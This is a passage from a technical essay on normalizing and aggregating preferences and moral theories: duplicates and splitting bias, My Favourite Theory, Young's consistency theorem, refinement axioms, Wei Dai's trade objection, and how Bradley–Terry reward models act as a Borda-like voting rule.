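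Both cases give the procedure the same list, (U, U, V). A procedure whose only input is this list must return the same result for both, so it gets at least one of them wrong, whatever formula it uses. Either the procedure must receive extra information about what the rows stand for, or its designer must decide in advance which case applies.

### Ways to count a value once

Weights can supply the missing information. If U and V have a weight of ½ each and the two copies of U share its half, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.55, as they would without the copy. Credences in moral theories work like this automatically, because the credence in a theory equals the sum of the credences in its versions. A new person adds new weight instead of sharing someone else's. But somebody has to supply the weights and notice the duplication. An algorithm that fails to identify "career success" and "making a name for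 myself" as the same value will give both of them full weight.

Armstrong's agenda merges similar partial preferences before it rescales and adds them. Merging requires a similarity threshold, and the result can change abruptly when two values cross it. If the procedure merges only exact duplicates, B wins with two copies of (10, 1, 0). But if one copy is changed to (10, 1.01, 0), the procedure counts both and A wins by 2 to 1.2. A looser threshold only moves the jump, and it can also merge two values that are nothing alike if a chain of similar values connects them. Merging identical values from different people is also clearly wrong, since 99 people who agree would count no more than one person who disagrees.

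To avoid the jump, we could reduce weights gradually as similarity increases. If similarity runs from 0 for unrelated inputs to 1 for identical ones, we can divide each input by the sum of its similarities to all the inputs, including itself. If U and V are unrelated, the two copies of U get ½ each and V gets 1, so B wins. A near-copy gets slightly more than ½. But duplication can still affect the result when inputs are partly similar. Suppose U has a similarity of ½ to another value, X. Each gets a weight of 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If X appears twice, U's weight falls to 0.5, while each copy of X gets 1/2.5, or 0.4, for a total of 0.8. This method also needs a measure of similarity, and it lowers a value's weight whenever another value becomes more similar to it, even if the person cares about both as much as before.

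### Splitting bias

People asked to share a weight among the parts of a value often do it incorrectly. Decision analysts help clients list their objectives in a *value tree*, where broad objectives branch into more specific attributes, and then ask how important each attribute is. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) compared trees that had the same three objectives but three, four, five or six attributes. Participants gave significantly more weight to objectives that the tree described in more detail. This *splitting bias* appeared with several ways of eliciting weights, although it was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from judgments of whole options.

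Part of the effect may come from averaging. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, reports an experiment in which one of two objectives got an average weight of 0.53. Its average weight rose to 0.64 after it was divided into four attributes and the other objective into two. Yet one participant in that average gave it almost the same weight before the division (0.77) as after it (0.79). Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, argue that averages over large groups tend toward equal weights whatever individuals do. Completely equal weights would have raised the objective's weight from 0.5 to 0.67, since it had four of the six attributes, which is close to the observed rise from 0.53 to 0.64.

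In the experiment behind *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), dividing an attribute changed individuals' weights, sometimes raising the attribute's weight and sometimes lowering it. Pöyhönen suggests this happens because people choose numbers that mainly express a rank order. Suppose someone always gives 100 points to the most important item, 90 to the next and 80 to the third. With two objectives, the more important one gets 100/190, or 53% of the weight. If we split it into two attributes that take the top two places, together they get 190/270, or 70%. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers a related explanation, in which people start from equal weights within each branch and adjust them too little. It uses this model to estimate and correct the bias.

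Telling people about the bias doesn't reliably prevent it. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tried instruction and training with local residents and students in a real case of regulating a lake and river system. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, report that the bias appeared even though participants were instructed to avoid it, and that some students treated the task as an arithmetic exercise.

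A similar effect occurs in choices between gambles. In *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, Guhling and Römeis (2026) showed 400 participants tables in which each column was a possible event. Splitting the event that favored the safer gamble into two columns, without changing its total probability or payoffs, raised the share of participants choosing that gamble by about 19.5 percentage points. A second split added only 6 or 7 points.

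One way to try to avoid splitting bias is to weight the broad objectives first and then divide each weight among its attributes, but the weights then depend on how the attributes are grouped. Marttunen and colleagues examined 61 real environmental and energy decisions, most of which used this method. They compared the largest and smallest branches in 103 sets of weights from lopsided trees. In 71% of the sets, attributes in the smallest branch had more weight on average than those in the largest. In 32%, the two branches had roughly equal total weights, as if participants had ignored how much each branch contained. If seven equally important attributes are split into branches of two and five, the larger branch should get 2.5 times as much weight. However, the smaller branches may have contained more important attributes, and Marttunen and colleagues point out that there is no independent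 way to find out which weights express someone's true opinion.

### Double counting with a random dictator

With random-dictator normalization, a duplicate counts for more than it does in an ordinary sum. With one U and one V, the divisors are 4.5 and 5, and A and B tie. With two copies of U, the random dictator picks A two thirds of the time, so giving U full control would raise U by less, and giving V full control would raise V by more. U's divisor falls to 9/3 = 3 and V's rises to 20/3 = 6.67. Each copy of U now favors A over B by 9/3 = 3, while V favors B by 10/6.67 = 1.5, so the two copies outweigh V by 4 to 1. In general, *k* copies together count *k*² times as much as V, because copying raises both the number of inputs on U's side and the size of each.

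This can quickly eliminate a compromise. Suppose the job worth 9 to both inputs is also available. Under range normalization, A beats it only if there are at least ten copies of U. Under random-dictator normalization, three copies are enough for A to win, 13.33 to 13.2.

If the copies share U's original weight, nothing changes, so the method passes the test for a value that someone has split correctly. The rich-get-richer problem remains. The weights already affect the divisors, so leaving them out of the final sum would avoid counting them twice. But an input with almost no weight would then still have an ordinary amount of influence, and would lose it suddenly when its weight reached zero. Armstrong's idea of using square roots avoids that jump but lets a value gain influence by being split. The square roots of two weights of 0.45 add up to 1.34, while the square root of a single weight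 of 0.9 is 0.95. Armstrong was unsure how much of a problem the double counting is.

### How finely should we divide moral theories?

Splitting a value matters most to a procedure that selects the value with the largest weight. *My Favourite Theory* is the view that if you are undecided between moral theories, you should follow the one in which you have the most credence. If a theory with 40% credence is counted as two theories with 20% each, a rival with 35% becomes the one to follow. Gustafsson and Torpman, who defended the view in 2014, proposed a rule that merges exact duplicates: two theories count as one if and only if you are certain that you will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things.

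MacAskill replied with a counterexample about prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Suppose someone has 5% credence in utilitarianism and 95% in prioritarianism, spread evenly over 20 versions because they don't know how much more such benefits matter. The versions might disagree about some future choice, so they count as separate theories with 4.75% each. Utilitarianism is then the favorite, and the person must follow it even when all 20 versions of prioritarianism recommend something else.

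In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) argues that the objection fails. If it relies on the principle that we should do whatever is most likely to be right, that principle leads to cycles like the one in Condorcet's paradox. If it relies on the claim that the 20 versions belong together, there is a non-arbitrary way to individuate theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. Gustafsson adds that theories with an arbitrary element, such as the exact degree of priority for the worse off, may deserve a bias against them.

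The appeal to versions that belong together seems too simple, because belonging together is a matter of degree. A version of prioritarianism that gives the worse off only the slightest priority is nearly utilitarianism, so any boundary will separate similar theories. Adding up credence-weighted values doesn't require a boundary, provided that the versions share a scale. Tarsney suggested a compromise in which we group theories whose values we can compare, add up the values within each group, and then follow the most plausible group. The boundaries then fall where values can no longer be compared.

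Gustafsson has since given up My Favourite Theory for a different reason. Suppose you have equal credence in two theories and are about to read a paper that will shift your credences to 60% in one theory and 40% in the other. You will then choose between an option worth 5 to the theory the paper favors and 1 to the other, and a second option worth 4 to both. My Favourite Theory picks the first option whichever theory the paper favors. Whichever theory is true, the paper has a 60% chance of favoring it, so according to that theory, always choosing the first option has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always choosing the second is worth 4. Gustafsson shows that the problem extends to the Borda rule and variance normalization, which also avoid direct comparisons between theories.

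### Combining values in stages

Someone who doesn't know the right way to divide values might want a procedure for which the division doesn't matter. A commenter on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* proposed such a test. If we partition the inputs into groups, combine each group, and then combine the results, the answer should not depend on the partition. For a profile of three inputs, this means that

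F(F(*u*₁, *u*₂), *u*₃) = F(*u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃),

where the combined input F(*u*₁, *u*₂) carries the total weight of its members.

A weighted sum passes if the inputs are already on a common scale and nobody rescales the intermediate results, because (U + V) + W = U + (V + W). Rescaling at each stage breaks this. Let W be the person's wish for financial security, which values the three jobs at (10, 8, 0). We put every input on a 0-to-1 scale, add two of them, put that sum back on a 0-to-1 scale, and give it a weight of 2 when adding the third:

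| Inputs combined first | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all three at once) | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.30 |
| U and W | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.30 |
| U and V | 2.75 | 2.80 | 0 |
| V and W | 1.93 | 2.10 | 0 |

U and W agree about the best and worst jobs, so their sum already runs from 0 to 2 and the rescaling has no effect. U and V mostly disagree, so their sum runs only from 0.3 to 1.1. Stretching that sum to run from 0 to 2 multiplies B's small lead over A by 2.5, so the rescaling gives more influence to groups with internal conflicts.

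This matters for Armstrong's agenda, which rescales after grouping. The problem should be small as long as each group contains only similar preferences. Rescaling also keeps duplicates within a group from counting twice, since the sum of two copies of U, put back on a 0-to-1 scale, is U again. If the procedure rescaled each partial preference only once, it would pass the regrouping test, but duplicates would count twice unless they shared a weight.

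Random-dictator normalization has another problem when values are combined in stages. Once we combine U and V, A and B tie, so the pair has no single favorite. If we choose A as the pair's favorite, which is also W's favorite, then W gains nothing from replacing the random dictator and W's divisor is zero. If we choose B, W's divisor is 1.33. The commenter suggested also including the favorites of combined subgroups in the random policy, which might make the test easier to pass.

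### Young's theorem and majority winners

Voting theorists usually require less. Young's *consistency* condition is a slightly stronger form of population consistency. It says that if two separate groups have any winners in common, those must be exactly the winners when the groups vote together. In 1975, Young proved that the only anonymous, neutral and continuous voting rules that satisfy this condition are *scoring rules*, which give a fixed number of points for each place in a voter's ranking and elect the option with the most points. Continuity here means roughly that enough copies of one group can outweigh any other group. The Borda rule and counting first places are both scoring rules. Scoring rules are consistent because an option with the most points in both groups also has the most in total. It is harder to prove that no other rules satisfy the theorem's conditions. *The axiomatic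 characterization of majority voting and scoring rules*, which presents Young's result for rules that return whole rankings, mentions a list of more than forty other characterizations of scoring rules.

Young's theorem assumes that voters submit rankings. In *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption*, Myerson drops that assumption and derives scoring rules from consistency, neutrality and a condition about overwhelming majorities. A ballot can then be a utility function that gives each option its rescaled utility as points. Any normalization that rescales each utility function independently of the others fits this pattern, so Myerson's theorem supports adding the rescaled utilities but doesn't determine which scale to use.

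Consistency conflicts with electing an option that beats every other by a majority. Take two groups of voters:

| First group | Second group |
|---|---|
| 2 voters: x, y, z | 2 voters: y, x, z |
| 2 voters: y, z, x | 1 voter: x, y, z |
| 2 voters: z, x, y | |

In the first group, anonymity and neutrality force a three-way tie. In the second, y beats x by 2 to 1 and z by 3 to 0, so a rule that elects majority winners must choose y. Consistency then requires y to be the only winner among all nine voters. But x beats both y and z by 5 to 4 in the combined group, so the same rule must elect x. The Borda rule elects y, with 11 points against 10 for x and 6 for z.

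For procedures that combine utilities, the requirement to elect majority winners seems easier to give up, because a 5 to 4 majority doesn't show how strongly anyone prefers x. Maximal lotteries avoid the conflict here because the two groups have no result in common. The first group's only maximal lottery gives each option a 1/3 chance, while the second group's picks y for certain, so the nine voters together can choose x without violating consistency.

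## What happens when the description of the world is refined?

A description of the world can count one situation as two, just as a profile can list one option or value twice. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong requires that if no input distinguishes two possible worlds, treating them as one or as two should not change the result. In his examples, the worlds differ in the color of a distant star, the color of the ink in a proposal, or the height of the next animal the agent sees. Every model of the world leaves out nearly all such details, so if a procedure fails this requirement, its results depend on where the designer stopped adding them.

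In the exact version, the agent is in one of three worlds, W₀, W₁ or W₂, with probabilities ρ₀, ρ₁ and ρ₂, and learns which one before acting. The choices in W₁ match those in W₂, and matching choices have the same utility under every input. The normalization must then be the same as if there were only W₀ and W₁, with probabilities ρ₀ and ρ₁ + ρ₂.

### The irrelevance axioms

Armstrong's earlier version, in *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, has two axioms. Suppose after some history ending in an action, the agent will observe either *o* or *o*′. A strategy from that point on has one part for each observation. The observation is *irrelevant* if we can match every part *s* that might follow *o* with a part σ(*s*) that might follow *o*′, so that *u*(*s*) = *u*(σ(*s*)) for every utility function *u* that the agent gives any credence.

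- Weak irrelevance: if *o* and *o*′ are the only possible observations and the difference between them is irrelevant, then making one impossible, so that the other always takes its place, does not change the combined utility function.
- Strong irrelevance: the same holds when the agent might also observe something else.

A commenter objected that the axioms were "riddled with type errors", meaning they applied functions to the wrong kind of input. In Armstrong's framework, a utility function assigns a number to a whole strategy, such as "A if red, B if blue", but the condition *u*(*s*) = *u*(σ(*s*)) applies it to half of a strategy. Armstrong edited the post so that *u*(*s*) meant the utility of *s* given the observation. The commenter replied that this was another type error, because an arbitrary function on strategies can't be divided in that way. For instance, if AA and BB are worth 10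 while AB and BA are worth 0, there is no separate utility for what the agent does after red.

Armstrong agreed that he had allowed too many utility functions. The commenter's repair allows only those that are a sum of one term for each observation, as in the earlier discussion of symmetry:

*u*(*s*, *t*) = *q* *u*ₒ(*s*) + (1 − *q*) *u*ₒ′(*t*),

where *q* is the probability of *o*. The commenter also pointed out that removing an observation changes the set of strategies, so the combined utility functions before and after have different domains and can't literally be equal. We can fix this by comparing only strategies that do the same thing after *o* as after *o*′.

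### Why variance normalization fails

Suppose the agent learns that it is in world *i*, which has probability *p*ᵢ, and then acts. Let Xᵢ be the utility of what it does there. A policy's expected utility is then Σ *p*ᵢXᵢ. If all policies have equal weight, a randomly drawn policy makes an independent choice in each world, so

Var(Σ *p*ᵢXᵢ) = Σ *p*ᵢ² Var(Xᵢ).

Let U depend only on what happens in one world and V only on what happens in another. Each world has probability ½, and each input has variance 1 within its own world. Over all policies, each input has variance (½)² = ¼. If we split V's world by the color of the star into two worlds with probability ¼ each, V's variance falls to (¼)² + (¼)² = ⅛. Variance normalization divides by the standard deviation, so V's weight rises by a factor of √2, or about 41%.

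Splitting the world into *n* equal parts multiplies V's weight by √*n*, so distinguishing a hundred shades of starlight would multiply it by ten. A random policy makes a separate choice for each shade, and the good and bad choices tend to cancel out. V's utilities therefore cluster more closely around their mean, and variance normalization scales them up to compensate.

This can change what the agent does. Suppose the three jobs, worth (10, 1, 0) to U and (0, 10, 3) to V, are open with probability ½. If they are closed, the person only has to decide whether to visit their parents. A visit is worth 6 to V and staying home is worth 0, while U is indifferent. After variance normalization, the two inputs' preferences between jobs A and B have these strengths:

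| Worlds where the jobs are closed | U's preference for A | V's preference for B | Job chosen if open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.00 | 1.94 | A |
| Two, separated by star color | 2.00 | 2.13 | B |

So mentioning the star in the case where there are no jobs changes which job the person takes when there are some.

The best policy does the best thing in every world, so the maximum of Σ *p*ᵢXᵢ is Σ *p*ᵢ max Xᵢ. The same holds for the minimum and the mean. If the maximum in V's world is M, that world contributes ½M before the split and ¼M + ¼M after it. Range, max-mean and mean-min normalization therefore pass. Under range normalization, the preference for A wins by 0.9 to 0.625 with either description.

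Armstrong's proof sketch relies on the same linearity, but it confusingly describes the combination of worlds as a mixture, which takes its value from world *j* with probability ρⱼ, rather than as a sum of random variables. If that were right, variance would pass too, because mixing two identical distributions gives the same distribution. Variance fails because a policy's expected utility is a sum over worlds.

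Range normalization also passes for a more general reason. If both colors are equally likely, "A if red, B if blue" has the same value for every input as an even gamble between A and B. The star therefore adds only redundant options, which Dhillon and Mertens's axioms require a procedure to ignore. The Nash product also passes if its fallback stays fixed, because lotteries already provided every combination of expected utilities that the new policies provide.

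In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong reports that random-dictator normalization also passes. An input's favorite policy can make the same choice whatever the star's color, so the divisors need not change. But when an input is indifferent, as U is about the visit, the procedure must break the tie without using the color.

Variance normalization can also pass if we apply it to single decisions instead of whole policies. The version that MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* averages the variance over the decisions the agent might face. If the choice in each world counts as a separate decision, world *i* contributes *p*ᵢ Var(Xᵢ) instead of *p*ᵢ² Var(Xᵢ), so splitting a world has no effect. In the job example, A then wins by 2.83 to 2.74 with or without the star. Armstrong's criticism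 is correct for his setup, where the options are policies, but it doesn't apply to this version.

### Armstrong's two tables

Armstrong published a table of which normalizations satisfy which axioms with each version of the test. The relevant rows are:

| Test | Range | Max-mean | Mean-min | Mean difference | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak irrelevance (earlier table) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
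| Strong irrelevance (earlier table) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Indistinguishable worlds (later table) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Variance satisfies weak irrelevance because the split shrinks every input's variance by the same factor, *q*² + (1 − *q*)². If the jobs are certain to be open and both star colors are equally likely, U's variance falls from 20.22 to 10.11 and V's from 17.56 to 8.78. Rescaling both inputs equally doesn't change the preferences that their sum represents, and the axiom concerns only those preferences. When the agent might also observe something else, the inputs can depend on it to different degrees, and their variances then shrink by different factors. The later test corresponds to strong irrelevance because it includes such a possibility, W₀.

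Mean-difference normalization fails even the weak test because how much the mean difference shrinks depends on how an input's utilities are distributed. U and V both have a mean difference of 4.44 over the three jobs. Over the nine policies that can respond to the star, the mean difference is 3.41 for U and 3.31 for V, so V gains about 3% in weight relative to U. B still wins here, but a shift of that size could reverse a closer result.

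The "yes" for variance under weak irrelevance needs a qualification.

Armstrong's definition covers any history after which exactly two observations are possible, even if earlier events could have gone differently. Suppose the person learns that the jobs are closed, drives home, and only then sees the star. Only two observations can follow the drive, but splitting that world still changes the choice from A to B. Variance is therefore guaranteed to pass only if the irrelevant observation comes before everything else.

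The other entries are correct, including those for cloning and the reflection axiom. Max-mean and mean-min fail the reflection axiom because they treat mirror-image inputs unequally.

### Normalizing before or after learning a fact

The refinement tests cover only facts that don't affect any input utility function. If a fact affects at least one of them, range normalization can give opposite priorities before and after the agent learns it.

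In the job example, U's range over all policies is ½ × 10 = 5, and V's is ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8. With those units, the agent plans to take A if the jobs are open. If it then learns that they are open and normalizes again, only the jobs count, both ranges are 10, and B wins by 1.1 to 1. The agent abandons its plan even though it always knew the jobs might be open.

*Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (Myerson, 1981) examines which rules avoid such reversals. Each rule chooses from a convex set of utility allocations, which list the utility each person gets. A rule is *linear* if it gives the same expected utilities whether it chooses before or after a lottery decides which set is available. Myerson proved that a linear rule that satisfies Pareto must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities with fixed weights.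 For two people, *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) shows that the linear rules that satisfy a weak form of Pareto are exactly the utilitarian rules that break ties in an egalitarian way.

Range normalization adjusts the weights to the available options, so it can't be linear in general. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian solution* (2018) shows that range normalization satisfies a weaker form of linearity. Replacing Nash's independence axiom with this condition and keeping his other three leads to relative utilitarianism instead of the Nash product. The paper also finds that relative utilitarianism, unlike the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, is efficient from the standpoint of someone who doesn't yet know which bargaining problem will arise. This efficiency can't hold for every lottery over problems, because the inputs' relative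 ranges may differ between problems.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord fix the units in advance. This prevents the reversal in the job example, but the agent's original uncertainty then continues to affect its priorities after that uncertainty is gone.

### Wei Dai's objection

In the earlier example of total utilitarianism in a universe of unknown size, learning the size makes the agent either give that theory priority or almost ignore it. Wei Dai (2014), in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, reached the same problem by thinking about trade.

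Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares mainly about the near term. They think the universe is equally likely to be small, able to support about 10¹²⁰ computations, or large, able to support unimaginably more. Both gain from a deal under which Tom gives Eve his whole $1 million if the universe is small, and Eve gives Tom $100,000 if it is large. Tom accepts these unequal terms because his money could do much more good in a large universe.

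Suppose one person is undecided between Tom's values and Eve's. In Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's *parliamentary model*, imaginary delegates represent the moral theories the person gives some credence, and bargain over what to do. Delegates with Tom's values would have traded away their votes in a small universe for votes in a large one. Wei Dai's best guess was that our universe is small. If so, delegates who care little about the distant future would now control the parliament.

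Ruling out such trades also has a cost, because the agent may then choose something that every theory considers worse than an alternative. Suppose again that controlling the future is worth 1 to total utilitarianism in a small universe and 1,000 in a large one, and always 1 to a rival theory. Compare two plans, assuming that partial control is worth a proportional amount:

| Plan | Expected value, total utilitarianism | Expected value, rival |
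|---|---|---|
| Each theory controls half of either universe | 250.25 | 0.5 |
| The rival controls all of the small universe and 40% of the large one | 300 | 0.7 |

Both theories favor the unequal plan before anyone knows the size of the universe. If the universe turns out to be small, the plan gives total utilitarianism nothing.

Armstrong's reply to this objection, in *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, was to normalize separately for each possible value *x* of the unknown facts. If π is the policy that is best for U and π′ is the default policy, the usual divisor is

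N = Σₓ P(*x*)(E[U | π, *x*] − E[U | π′, *x*]),

and the separate divisors are

Nₓ = E[U | π, *x*] − E[U | π′, *x*].

If the default gives total utilitarianism no control, N is 500.5, while Nₓ is 1 in the small universe and 1,000 in the large one. After dividing by Nₓ, control is worth 1 to total utilitarianism in either universe, so learning the universe's size no longer changes the theory's priority.

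Armstrong noticed that the expected value of U/Nₓ is not the same as U/N, and asked whether there was an obvious improvement. The mismatch is serious because dividing by a number that depends on *x* is not a positive affine transformation, so it changes the preferences. Total utilitarianism values control of the large universe a thousand times as much as control of the small one, but the rescaled function values them equally. By that function, the unequal plan is no better for total utilitarianism than the even split, since it gives up half of one universe to gain a tenth of another. The reversal disappears only because the procedure has replaced total utilitarianism with a different theory.

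Someone also has to decide which facts to separate worlds by. Separating them by the star's color doesn't change the result, because Nₓ is the same for both colors. But separating them by whether the jobs are open makes B win instead of A. If the procedure separated worlds by every possible fact, no input could have more at stake in one world than in another.

Commenters on Wei Dai's post suggested other approaches. One argued that a philanthropist who learns that the universe is large should spend more on the long term because the opportunities there now look better. This requires no hypothetical deal, but it assumes that the philanthropist can already compare short-term and long-term benefits on one scale. Another considered whether the parliament should vote on each decision separately or settle everything in a single vote. Separate votes miss trades across time that would be improvements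 by every theory's standards. A single vote is harder to carry out and would have to include plans for every way the person's moral credences might later change. The commenter guessed that the single vote was better, but found both options less intuitive than the parliament had first seemed.

A procedure that returns one fixed utility function has to work something like the single vote, because its weights can't change when the agent learns more. The designer still has to choose what information to use when setting those weights, and a different choice can give a different function.

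### Should impossible outcomes count?

A description can also include impossible outcomes. A commenter on *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* thought that removing one shouldn't have much effect. Otherwise, someone could rig the procedure against a moral theory by adding impossible outcomes that are extremely good or bad under that theory and nearly neutral under its rival. Under range normalization, these outcomes would widen the first theory's range and so reduce its weight.

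Armstrong's setup avoids the simplest version of this problem because it uses the expected utilities of policies, which an outcome with zero probability can't affect. Now suppose that A, B and C are certain to be available, and the bad job on another continent, worth 0 to U and −10 to V, is available with probability *q*. V's range is then 10 + 10*q*. B beats A as long as *q* is below 1/9, so a remote chance of the bad job doesn't change the choice, though a small chance of something far worse still could.

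Normalizing over every conceivable option would bring back the impossible ones. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject this approach, partly because many moral theories value an option differently depending on what else is available, so the options in a single list of all conceivable options may not have well-defined values.

But the commenter on Armstrong's post also saw a reason not to exclude impossible outcomes entirely. A plan made before anyone knows which outcomes are possible can satisfy Pareto only if the relative weights of the theories don't depend on what turns out to be achievable. Suppose that *q* is ½ when the agent sets its units. V's range is then 15, so A beats B. If the agent later learns that the job on the other continent never existed, dropping it from the description makes B win. Keeping the original weights means choosing A because of an outcome that the agent now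 knows is impossible.

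## Do reward models trained on human comparisons pass the tests?

Companies that train language models already use a procedure of this kind. Human annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A *reward model* learns to give each response a number, its reward, that fits those choices. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce responses with high rewards. The annotators' preferences are the inputs, the responses are the options, and the reward function is the result.

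The usual way to fit the rewards comes from a model of choice that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that an annotator comparing responses y and z picks y with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimizes the *Bradley–Terry loss*, which is the sum over all comparisons of

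−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

A comparison adds a lot to the loss when the losing response has a much higher reward than the winner.

This model treats disagreement as noise around a single set of rewards that all annotators share. Halpern and colleagues point out that annotators may really disagree about what is good. Training then combines their conflicting preferences into one set of rewards, so it works as a voting rule even if nobody intended it to.

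### Why learned rewards follow Borda scores

Suppose there are unlimited comparisons and each response can have any reward, regardless of the others' rewards. Let *p*(y, z) be the share of annotators who pick y over z, and let *q*(z) be the probability that a randomly drawn response is z. A slight increase in r(y) changes the loss at a rate proportional to

Σ *q*(z)[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − *p*(y, z)],

where the sum runs over all responses z. At the minimum this rate must be zero, so

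Σ *q*(z)σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ *q*(z)*p*(y, z).

The right side is the probability that y beats a random response, which is y's Borda score up to a change of scale. The left side is the win rate that the rewards predict for y. It depends on y only through r(y) and increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score has a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo published the equation in 1929 in work on tournament results.

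An unrestricted reward model therefore has the Borda rule's strengths and weaknesses. In particular, its ranking depends on which responses are in the data. It also satisfies anonymity only if all annotators contribute equally many comparisons.

### Near-copies of a response

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give an example with three groups of annotators, whose own rewards for three responses are:

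| | 40% | 30% | 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4.61 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.53 |
| b | 2.30 | 0 | 4.61 | 2.30 |
| c | 0 | 4.61 | 2.30 | 2.07 |

If each annotator chooses as Bradley and Terry assumed, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. Minimizing the loss, with rewards shifted to average zero, gives 0.12 to a, 0 to b and −0.12 to c. The order is right, but the gaps are only about half as large as those between the true averages. Adding an exact copy of c makes comparisons with c count twice as much, which helps b and hurts a. The new rewards are 0.04 for a, 0.14 for b and −0.09 for each copy of c, so b now ranks first.

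It is easy to merge exact copies before training, but rewordings of the same answer are harder to deal with. Procaccia and colleagues call a training method *robust to approximate clones* if for every δ > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that adding a response within distance ε of an existing one

- gives those two responses rewards within δ of each other, and
- changes the reward of every response already in the data by at most δ.

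The definition applies only when the win rates in the data match those in the population. With few comparisons, adding a near-copy provides new evidence about what people want, and the rewards should reflect it.

Standard training fails this test, as the example shows. The proposed repair gives each response y a weight w(y) and multiplies the loss from each comparison of y and z by w(y)w(z). The weight is the share of all possible responses that lie closer to y than to any other response in the data. Suppose, for instance, that the possible responses form a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the last corner appears at (0.9, 1), the weights become:

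| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.9, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.025 | 0.395 |

The near-copy takes most of the original's weight, but together they have 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 the original had alone. The total changes less when the copy is closer to the original.

Like the earlier idea, this method lets clones share a weight, but it uses distance between responses instead of a prior over options. The designer still has to make a similar judgment. Distances between texts usually come from an embedding, which represents each text as a list of numbers. The proof assumes that annotators' rewards change only gradually with this distance, but two medical answers that recommend 5 and 50 milligrams of a drug could be close together in an embedding and very different in value. The guarantee would then hold only for copies much closer together than those two answers. The designer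 also has to decide which responses count as possible, because a response next to a large region of nonsense gets a large weight.

Delemazure's impossibility result for approximate clones doesn't apply to the weighted loss's guarantee, because his approximate clones can look very different to a few voters and he requires the winner to stay the same. The guarantee covers only the rewards, so a near-copy can still change which response ranks first if the top two rewards are almost equal.

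Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions focused on food, art or romance, and also played the annotators. The annotators formed three groups with the same pattern of preferences as in the table, with romance as a, art as b and food as c. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, which are near-copies of the food descriptions. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. With standard training, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. With the weighted loss, the averages hardly changed between the datasets. The result also held for another definition of the possible responses.

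The experiment shows that the problem can occur with real text, but not how common it is. It used one prompt and simulated annotators, and the researchers told the model which topics to write about. They note that ordinary answers to the prompt might not fall into such distinct categories.

### When everyone prefers a response that gets a lower reward

So far we have assumed that each response can have any reward. But a reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared, so it computes the reward from features of the text. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest kind, a *linear* reward, which is a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss over linear rewards can violate Pareto.

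Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a smaller example that shows what goes wrong. It has one annotator, three responses, two features, and a limit on the size of the weights (their squares must sum to 1). Suppose the annotator's own weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 1:

| Response | Features | Annotator's utility | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
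| x | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| y | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| z | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The learned weights are about 0.998 and 0.056, so z gets a higher reward than y even though the only annotator prefers y. Two of the three comparisons involve x, which differs greatly from y and z, mainly in the first feature. Responses y and z differ by only 0.1 in each feature. Since the total weight is limited, putting nearly all of it on the first feature reduces the loss from the two comparisons with x by much more than it adds to the loss from the comparison between y and z.

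Without the limit, scaling up the annotator's own weights would keep improving the fit to all three comparisons. But disagreement between annotators can have the same effect as a limit, because a large gap in rewards adds a lot to the loss whenever an annotator disagrees with it. Suppose three annotators compare four responses with features (2, 1), (1, 1), (−0.01, 0.01) and (0, 0). Two annotators weight the features 1 and 2, and the third weights them −1 and 0. All three prefer the third response to the fourth. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest with weights of about 0.33 and 0.21, which give the fourth response a higher reward than the third.

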